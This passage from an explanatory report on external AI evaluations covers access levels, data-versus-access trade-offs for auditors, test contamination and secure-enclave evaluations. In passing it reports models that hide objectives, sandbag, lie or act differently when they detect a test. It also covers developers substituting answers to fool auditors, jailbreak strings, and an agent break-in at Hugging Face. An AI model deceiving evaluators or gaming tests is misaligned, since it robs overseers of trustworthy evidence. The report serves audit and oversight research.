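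OpenAI later withdrew probabilities from many of its newer models. A post on its user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes getting probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. Hiding every probability may not be enough to keep a model's scores hidden. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered information about the scores using only the model's chosen tokens, by exploiting how computers round numbers when adding a bonus to a score.

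The damage to OpenAI and Google was probably small. Width gives a rival a clue to a model's size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) looks one layer deeper, but it recovers only the presence of a bottleneck there, not the layer's weights. The attack is also conspicuous, since measuring one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo took up to 40 million queries. An anonymous customer might get away with that more easily than an evaluator working under contract. A developer that refuses to show an evaluator token probabilities therefore needs a better reason than protecting its model's width. It does have reason to be cautious about new kinds of access, because two of the most experienced companies in the field had unknowingly let customers extract this information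 for a few dollars.

### Access, information and time

Evaluators also need time and background information to use a model effectively. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and the length of the evaluation as three separate choices, then combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They propose the levels as an interpretation of the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

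| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, written reasoning, helpful-only version, copies from earlier in training, safety filters on or off | Instructions built into the product, risky topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter verdicts, ordinary fine-tuning | Also the methods behind internal tests, and settings for tools and data access | At least 20 working days |
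| AL3 | Also activations, gradients (how the result would shift if each internal number changed slightly), fine-tuning towards any goal, the filters themselves | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on employees' access | More than 20 working days |

AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation result. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2, and they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

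Some evaluations have been too short to meet AL1. In 2025, the safety lab Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run tests they already have but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A clean result after a few days mostly shows that the model has no obvious fault. Longer evaluations cause delay, and in 20 working days the developer may change the model so much that the evaluator has tested a substantially different model from the one released.

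The amount of information developers share can vary just as much. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This revealed almost nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full internal reports, an evaluator could check whether a poor score reflected the model's limits or a badly run test.

Separating the three choices also allows better agreements. A developer worried about revealing its training methods could offer deep access to the model while saying little about how it was trained.

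The labels for access levels are less dependable than the lists of what each level allows. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say grey-box access doesn't allow it. A report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore leaves readers unsure what the evaluator could do. According to a digest by Smart Thinking (2026), the UK defence think tank RUSI has recommended that everyone adopt a shared set of access levels.

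Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't generally replace another. For example, a hidden trigger may be very hard to find from a model's outputs, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset. But they suggest that token probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs.

### How far data can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how auditors could trade these three resources against each other. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks while varying the level of access, the amount of data (the number of queries or transcripts) and the amount of compute (the size of the probe). Access ranged from the model's output alone, through its scores, to layers progressively further from the output. They ran every combination 64 times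 with different random starting points, then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor could substitute one resource for the other.

#### Measuring unfairness

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

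Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it directly. An auditor measuring fairness gaps therefore loses little if the developer withholds the model's internals.

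#### Catching a substituted answer

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues tried this with 1,500 small classifiers, using substitute queries that looked plausible but reversed the model's decision.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

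Probes given only the model's decision scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

This is a serious problem for any rule that grants deeper access only after suspicious outputs. The outputs here never look suspicious, so the evaluator would never get the access that could expose the deception. The experiment may also make deeper access look more effective than it is, because the dishonest developer passes on genuine activations from the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues think faking several layers would be harder than faking an answer, but they didn't test this.

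#### Detecting lies

For the third task, they used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

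| Transcripts | No internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROC scores. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scores only 0.02 lower than one with 100 transcripts and activations from a single layer, so a developer unwilling to reveal activations could offer thirty times as many transcripts instead. The best result, though, requires both internal access and the larger set of transcripts. The layer nearest the output supplied nearly all the benefit of internal access, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

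The averages combine very different results for different models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of one model might be wrong for another. The experiment probably also understates how useful token probabilities are, because Goyal and colleagues gave the probes only a summary of eight numbers. The full list of scores would contain most of the information in the model's final activations, as the attack by Carlini and colleagues showed.

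The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On one kind of lie, probes on two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. When the probes had access to internal layers, extra transcripts usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Larger probes improved results by only about 0.03.

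Even a detector that scored 0.90 would be hard to use if lies were rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 10% of honest replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 were a lie, then out of 10,000 replies it would catch 9 of the 10 lies and raise 999 false alarms.

#### What carries over to frontier models

Small classifiers suit this kind of research because Goyal and colleagues could train well over a thousand of them, look at every layer and know the right answer each time, which no evaluator can do with a frontier model. That makes the experiments good evidence about why a resource helps. More outputs will answer a question about outputs unless someone has tampered with them. This should also hold for much larger systems.

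The numbers may not carry over to a real audit. The classifiers took in five values and had three hidden layers, so examining all three was easy. The language models were far more realistic, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one audit task, with benchmark data, and the lies used for training were ones the models had been instructed to tell. An evaluator looking for unprompted deception in a frontier model wouldn't have 3,000 labelled examples of it. The lower figure of 0.67 is therefore a better guide to a real audit than 0.98, and even 0.67 may be too optimistic for a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

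### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Black-box testers have far too many possible inputs to try, so they have to guess which ones matter. They can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box methods can search for failures systematically and find some that people would be very unlikely to guess, such as gibberish strings that defeat a model's safeguards. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box methods on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones.

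Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. Two models with the same training data and design can behave differently, so auditors need to test a model, not just read its documentation, to establish how it behaves. Black-box tests also expose few secrets, work before release and don't need rewriting whenever a developer changes the model's architecture. But Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the developer replaces the model's answers with others, as in the experiment that Cen later designed with Goyal and Ho, or if the model recognises that it is being tested.

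The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and that it can't reveal what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often auditors need more than black-box access. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one.

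One proposal treats an audit as a statistical test, with a presumption that one side has to overturn. This helps explain when black-box access is enough. If the law presumes that a model is safe, an evaluator can overturn the presumption with a single dangerous output, and black-box access may be all it needs. If the law presumes that a model is dangerous, black-box testing is much weaker. After 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1 in 1,000. But the result provides almost no evidence about whether the model misbehaves when it reads a secret phrase.

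Experiments with deeper access have had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. A team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much each helped.

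In *AuditBench* (2026), by contrast, the most effective auditing tools worked entirely by questioning the model. An AI agent searched a range of models for hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, using a different tool each time. Tools that read activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. Probes helped more in the sandbagging game, where black-box methods had failed, but they produced so many false alarms that the team struggled to trust them.

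Casper and colleagues are right that black-box testing can't rule out that a model is dangerous, but reading the model's activations can't yet do so reliably either. For now, the better reasons for deeper access are that fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities, internal records can show evaluators where to look, and activations can expose a substituted answer. If a developer will grant only some of these, an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should probably ask for fine-tuning and internal test results before activations.

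## The evaluator's own secrets: test questions and methods

Keeping a model on the developer's own servers protects the weights, but it lets the developer see the evaluator's questions. A developer may reasonably want to know whether a test is sound before accepting the result. But the test is worth less once the developer has examined it, so the evaluator now faces the same problem as the seller in Arrow's paradox.

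### What each side hides and needs

Bucknall and colleagues define the problem using sets. The developer, M (for "model owner"), has a private set, P_M, which contains whatever it wants to hide from the evaluator, and a required set, R_M, which contains whatever it needs from the evaluator. The evaluator, E, has corresponding sets, P_E and R_E. A privacy problem exists if either side requires something the other wants to hide, and a mutual privacy problem exists if both do:

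P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ picks out the items that two sets have in common, and ≠ ∅ means that there is at least one.

In Bucknall and colleagues' notation, P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ means that the evaluator requires something the developer wants to keep private. Their paper explains it the other way round, as the developer wanting to know something that the evaluator would like to keep private. The slip doesn't affect their definition of a mutual privacy problem, which requires both conditions.

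Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a model can help with cyberattacks.

| Party | Private set | Required set |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, model weights | The evaluator's prompts, evidence that the evaluator's computers are secure |
| Evaluator | The evaluator's prompts, scoring rule | Training data, model version |

The evaluator wants the training data to check whether the model has already seen similar problems, and the developer wants the prompts to check that nobody is using the test as cover for a real attack. This is a mutual privacy problem because each side wants information that the other wants to keep private.

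But the developer only needs to know that the prompts stayed within the agreed limits, not what they were. Bucknall and colleagues count such an assurance as information too. If the developer accepted it in place of the prompts, the second overlap would disappear. The difficulty is producing an assurance that the developer has reason to believe.

The model version is much easier to deal with. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. Evaluators need this identifier because similar names can refer to very different systems. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% or 88% on ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles, depending on how much computing power it used, but the o3-medium version that OpenAI later released scored 53%. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some prompts to a weaker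 model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

### What a leak does to a test

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 200-question test, but has memorised the answers to 40. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, so it scores 60% instead of 50%.

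The harm from contamination depends on what the test measures. Contamination of a hacking test makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and the likely result is a false alarm. If the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, contamination makes the model look safer than it is. A developer that wanted to cheat could also use leaked hacking questions to train the model to fail them.

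Checking for contamination means comparing the test questions with the training data, so either the evaluator or the developer has to show its secret to the other or to a third party. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or memorized it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that people have posted plenty of TikZ animals online, which the model may have seen in training.

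A developer may not need the questions if it knows what kind of test to expect. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of ARC-AGI, consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had improved much more over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, a private set of similar games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on that type of game, though the Witness results couldn't show what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, said the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

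### A test set that leaks slowly

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, plans for some leakage. The second version of the test has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Before sending the semi-private tasks to a commercial model, ARC Prize requires the developer to agree not to keep them. It also turns off web search so that the model can't leak them in a search query, and releases a new version about once a year.

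ARC Prize also compares scores on the semi-private tasks with scores on the public ones, which anyone can train on. If models used to score 80% on the public tasks and 70% on the semi-private ones, and the semi-private score rises to 79% while the public score stays the same, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This is only a warning sign, because a model that had become better at unfamiliar puzzles would also close the gap. The comparison stops working when scores approach 100%, because there is almost no room for a gap. On the first version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 98.5% for the newest leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

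ARC Prize has more control over tests of open-source entries, because the entrants hand over their whole program and ARC Prize runs it on the hidden tasks itself. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept the same terms because, unlike those entrants, it still has secrets to protect.

### Promises not to keep the questions

Under a zero data retention agreement, a developer promises not to keep the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. Bucknall and colleagues were unsure whether developers applied such agreements to external evaluations, or whether anyone could verify compliance. The evaluator cannot tell from the model's answers whether the server stored its prompts. The developer could open its logs to inspection, but it would struggle to prove that no other copy existed. If the developer broke its promise, the evaluator could sue, but it would first have to show that a high score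 came from the developer's use of its questions rather than from a better model.

Developers can also have a safety reason for keeping prompts. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began storing prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic may keep flagged material for longer than 30 days.

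Those exceptions are awkward for anyone testing dangerous capabilities. Questions about hacking or pathogens look a lot like misuse, so reviewers are probably most likely to see the most sensitive tests.

ARC Prize initially declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of the new rule, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It has since published scores for the first two versions of ARC-AGI, presumably after agreeing with Anthropic on how to handle the tasks. The refusal gave ARC Prize some leverage, more than an evaluator with a less famous test would have had, because Anthropic was launching a flagship model without a score on a well-known test.

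Anthropic's paying customers also objected to the rule. In September the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price*, gives customers the same privacy as zero retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* still requires 30-day retention for these models unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. CX Today also reported that OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to look for misuse without keeping prompts or outputs. A system like that could give the developer the oversight it needs without storing test questions, but evaluators would still have to trust that it worked as described.

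### When the developer pays for the test

A developer can also get hold of a test by commissioning it. OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to produce 300 difficult problems for FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns the problems and has both the questions and the solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about this arrangement, and Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

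In a statement in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. That is weaker than a written zero-retention contract, and OpenAI had the answers as well as the questions. Withholding 50 solutions helps, because a developer would need expert mathematicians to work them out, but it could still tell from the questions which areas of mathematics to train its model in.

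### The Volkswagen comparison

Secrecy about methods can matter as much as secrecy about questions. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When it detected no test, it made the emissions controls less effective. Bucknall and colleagues think Volkswagen probably couldn't have written such precise software without knowing the test conditions in such detail.

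An AI developer wouldn't need software like Volkswagen's to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place. It also controls the model throughout, so it could change the model's behaviour during the test. Volkswagen's cars belonged to other people, and anyone could measure one's emissions on an ordinary road. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator would be to test a released model as an anonymous customer, but that would rule out unreleased models and deeper access.

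Knowing the scoring rule can be enough to spoil a result. Suppose a safety filter catches 70 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 45 of 900 harmless ones. If the developer learns that the evaluator will count only the share of harmful requests caught, it can set the filter to block everything. The filter then scores 100% but is useless, because it also blocks all 900 harmless requests.

### The case for letting developers look

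Developers know their models best, and an evaluator that hides its methods from them can't use that knowledge. After METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's "clever and well-designed" approach.

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 shows how much test methods can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test. According to The Decoder, the software connecting the model to the games discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official test. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up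 made for fair comparisons between developers. It now labels results from that set-up separately from those that use a developer's own features.

A mistake like this in a test about biological weapons could lead an evaluator to clear a dangerous model. The developer would also have less reason to report the mistake, because developers usually want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, whereas OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator can rely less on the developer's goodwill by sharing the software that connects the model to the test while keeping the questions secret. ARC Prize publishes this software, so OpenAI could find the problem without seeing the hidden games.

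Secret tests also escape public criticism. Epoch had second reviewers check a random sample of FrontierMath problems and estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch has published only 12 problems, so outsiders had little chance of noticing how unreliable the test was. Secrecy may not have caused the errors, though, since few people could have checked such difficult mathematics anyway.

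Bucknall and colleagues accept much of this case. On collaboration, they reply that developers could provide most of the help by giving evaluators more access to the model and more information about it. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence. On public criticism, they suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about less sensitive tests. ARC Prize has a modest version of such vetting, in which three academics review its testing policy but not every result.

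For some tests, the evaluator can publish the questions once testing is over. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems between October 2 and 5, 2026. On October 14 it published the problems, human and AI solutions, source code, referee reports and system logs. Developers had no time to train their systems on the questions, and critics could then check everything. But First Proof has to find new problems for each round, and thirty experts met to grade the last one. An evaluator also could not publish questions that would help someone build a weapon.

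### A neutral intermediary

Bucknall and colleagues also propose using a third party, trusted by both sides, that would see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needed to know. In the cyberattack example, the third party could compare the prompts with the training data, tell the evaluator that 8 of its 200 questions had leaked, and assure the developer that every prompt had stayed within the agreed limits, all without showing either side the other's secrets.

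Using an intermediary needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up some control of the process, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy and unbiased. Holding secrets from both sides would also make it a more attractive target for thieves than either the evaluator or the developer's test logs. If the developer ran the model, the intermediary would need enough access to the developer's servers to be confident that nothing was recording the prompts. If the intermediary ran it, the developer would have to hand over the weights, unless secure enclaves could keep the intermediary from reading them.

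## Secure enclaves: inspection without keeping a copy

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is hardware that runs a program on data the machine's operator cannot read. It could serve as a neutral intermediary without any person seeing both sides' secrets. The developer sends in its model, the evaluator sends in its questions, and only the agreed results come out. In principle, this resolves the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

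### How an enclave evaluation works

According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that even the machine's operating system can't read this memory, and that the hardware disables the debugging tools programmers normally use to watch a program run.

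Each side also needs to know which program will handle its secrets. The enclave shows this with an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software it is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short code that changes if anything in that layer changes. The chip then signs the hashes. A hash doesn't show what a program does, so the programmers publish their source code in a form that always compiles to the same result. Anyone can compile it and check that its hashes match the signed ones.

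Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions about cyberattacks and a developer has a secret model. The evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. Both sides approve the program that will run the test, including what it may send out and to whom.
2. One side rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave, which creates a new pair of keys for encrypting and decrypting data. The decryption key never leaves the enclave.
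3. Each side sends the enclave a random number and receives an attestation containing that number, the hashes and the encryption key. The random number proves that the attestation is new. If any hash is wrong, that side stops here.
4. The developer encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its questions so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave decrypts both in protected memory, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
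6. The enclave sends out the agreed result, perhaps "62 of 200 correct", and shuts down. That destroys the memory key, so nobody can read whatever remains.

The first step is difficult because the code can be secret too. A developer's code for running a model reveals the model's architecture, and an evaluator's code may reveal its scoring rule. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. The enclave would confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. Each side would then know that the other's hidden code couldn't leak anything, even without knowing what that code did.

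### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It put no real secrets at risk, because GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

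The researcher wrote the test using made-up versions of the model and the data. Reviewers on both sides approved the code, an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it, and the results went only to the researcher. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The trial covered only the simplest kind of evaluation, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts. The researcher could also see the model's entire architecture. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would object to revealing the architecture of its own model.

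Two years later, in August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave holding real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had kept in reserve and never given to any model. The prompts covered topics such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

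However, Google had a lot of control over this set-up. An enclave is supposed to stay secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

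An evaluator who suspected Google of wanting to cheat would therefore still have had to trust it to some extent. But the pilot protected against accidents much better than a promise not to keep prompts. One badly configured log could save questions sent through an ordinary interface, while saving questions sent to the enclave would have required Google to defeat the security of its own product.

### What has been built since, and what it costs

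Other prototypes extend what an enclave can prove. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes one that ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an openly available model. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built KNOX for regulators who want to check an AI agent's actions as well as its answers. For each task, KNOX lists the tools and system calls the agent should need, blocks any action that doesn't match, and produces a signed record that several regulators can check independently. Duddu and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of the behaviour they want to catch. They tested KNOX with openly available models, so it has not yet been used to protect secret weights.

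Encryption adds little time to ordinary tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's version slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Duddu and colleagues put the overhead of KNOX's attestations at under 1%.

Encryption in an enclave slows a model more when evaluators inspect its internals. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight NVIDIA chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company Tinfoil provided the enclave, report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Encryption added 6.7% to the time for ordinary use, but 33.4% when the evaluators also recorded the model's activations. The graphics chip computes at nearly full speed in an enclave, but its messages to and from the main processor must be encrypted.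 Normally the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, so it needs few messages. The tool that copies out activations can't work during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of instructions one at a time.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings from a test in which the overheads were slightly higher:

| Set-up | Without encryption | With encryption | Extra time |
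|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Replay switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Replay off, activations recorded | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Recording activations slows the model more than encryption does. It made the model about three and a half times slower without an enclave, and adding the enclave brought the total to nearly five times. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better tools could switch off replay only for the layers under study. Even if they can't, an evaluator with twenty working days has time to wait a few more seconds for each answer.

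A more serious obstacle is that few organisations can yet set up and check an enclave with confidence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and working systems "substantial" and notes that different makes of enclave have no common standard for attestation. The Gemini pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a secret model works. In November 2026, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) advertised a Brussels event that would include a proposal for a European pilot.

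### Where an enclave can leak

Enclaves offer weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that an enclave isn't designed to be secure against a physical attacker, and KNOX excludes such attacks from its guarantees. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggested that either party could host the enclave on its own infrastructure. That seems unwise if the host has both physical access and a motive to read the other side's secrets. A cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better choice.

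Software flaws can also undo the protection. Meta built enclaves so that WhatsApp could summarise people's messages without Meta reading them. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any input left out of the attestation, and any missing check, can become a vulnerability. An evaluator who sees a valid attestation knows which program is running, but not whether it has flaws.

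The agreed output can also give away too much. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave in which evaluators can study a model's internal computations, with controls on what they take away. A limit on the size of exports would protect the weights fairly well. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1's weights take up 744 gigabytes, so an evaluator who could export only 100 megabytes would leave with less than one part in 7,000. But the limit wouldn't protect a training method that can be described in a paragraph.

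An attestation can include a hash of the weights, but that wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model other than the one it submitted. To rule this out, customers would need attestations too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that comes close to providing them. Its public policy specifies which versions of the model and its instructions the enclave may run.

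### Making disclosure depend on a deal

Stephenson and colleagues use an enclave to solve the hold-up problem between an inventor and an investor. Each side sends an AI agent into the enclave, and the investor gives its agent a budget. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, the investor's agent judges its value, and they negotiate a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

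The investor can no longer gain by refusing to pay, because an investor who doesn't pay never receives the idea. If the two agents split the gain evenly, the inventor's share of the idea's value is

θ = (1 + α₀)/2

where α₀ is the fraction that the inventor could get alone. With the earlier figure of 0.4 for α₀, the inventor gets 70% of the idea's value instead of 40%, and the investor gets 30% instead of nothing. The budget limits the damage if the investor's agent misjudges the price.

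An evaluation needs a slightly different rule. Before the test begins, both sides have to commit to releasing the result, because if either could cancel after its agent had seen it, a developer would cancel whenever its model failed. In the design used for the Gemini pilot, they choose the recipients when they submit their code. The enclave's host can still switch it off, but without seeing the result, the host wouldn't know whether doing so would help. The evaluator could also tell the public that the host had stopped the test.

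### How valuable a secret can an enclave protect?

Stephenson and colleagues accept that enclaves aren't perfectly secure. They suggest dividing a secret among several enclave providers so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it but a smaller group learns nothing. The secret is safe if *k* providers would lose more, on average, by stealing it than they would gain.

Let ω be the value of the secret, which the thieves would share equally. Each provider that takes part has an independent probability *p* of getting caught. If the authorities catch one, they catch them all, and each pays a penalty *C* and gains nothing. The probability that they all escape is (1 − p)^k, so each provider's expected gain is

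(1 − p)^k × ω/k

The probability that at least one gets caught is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so each provider's expected penalty is

[1 − (1 − p)^k] × C

Theft doesn't pay if the gain is no larger than the penalty. Rearranging gives the greatest value that the arrangement can protect:

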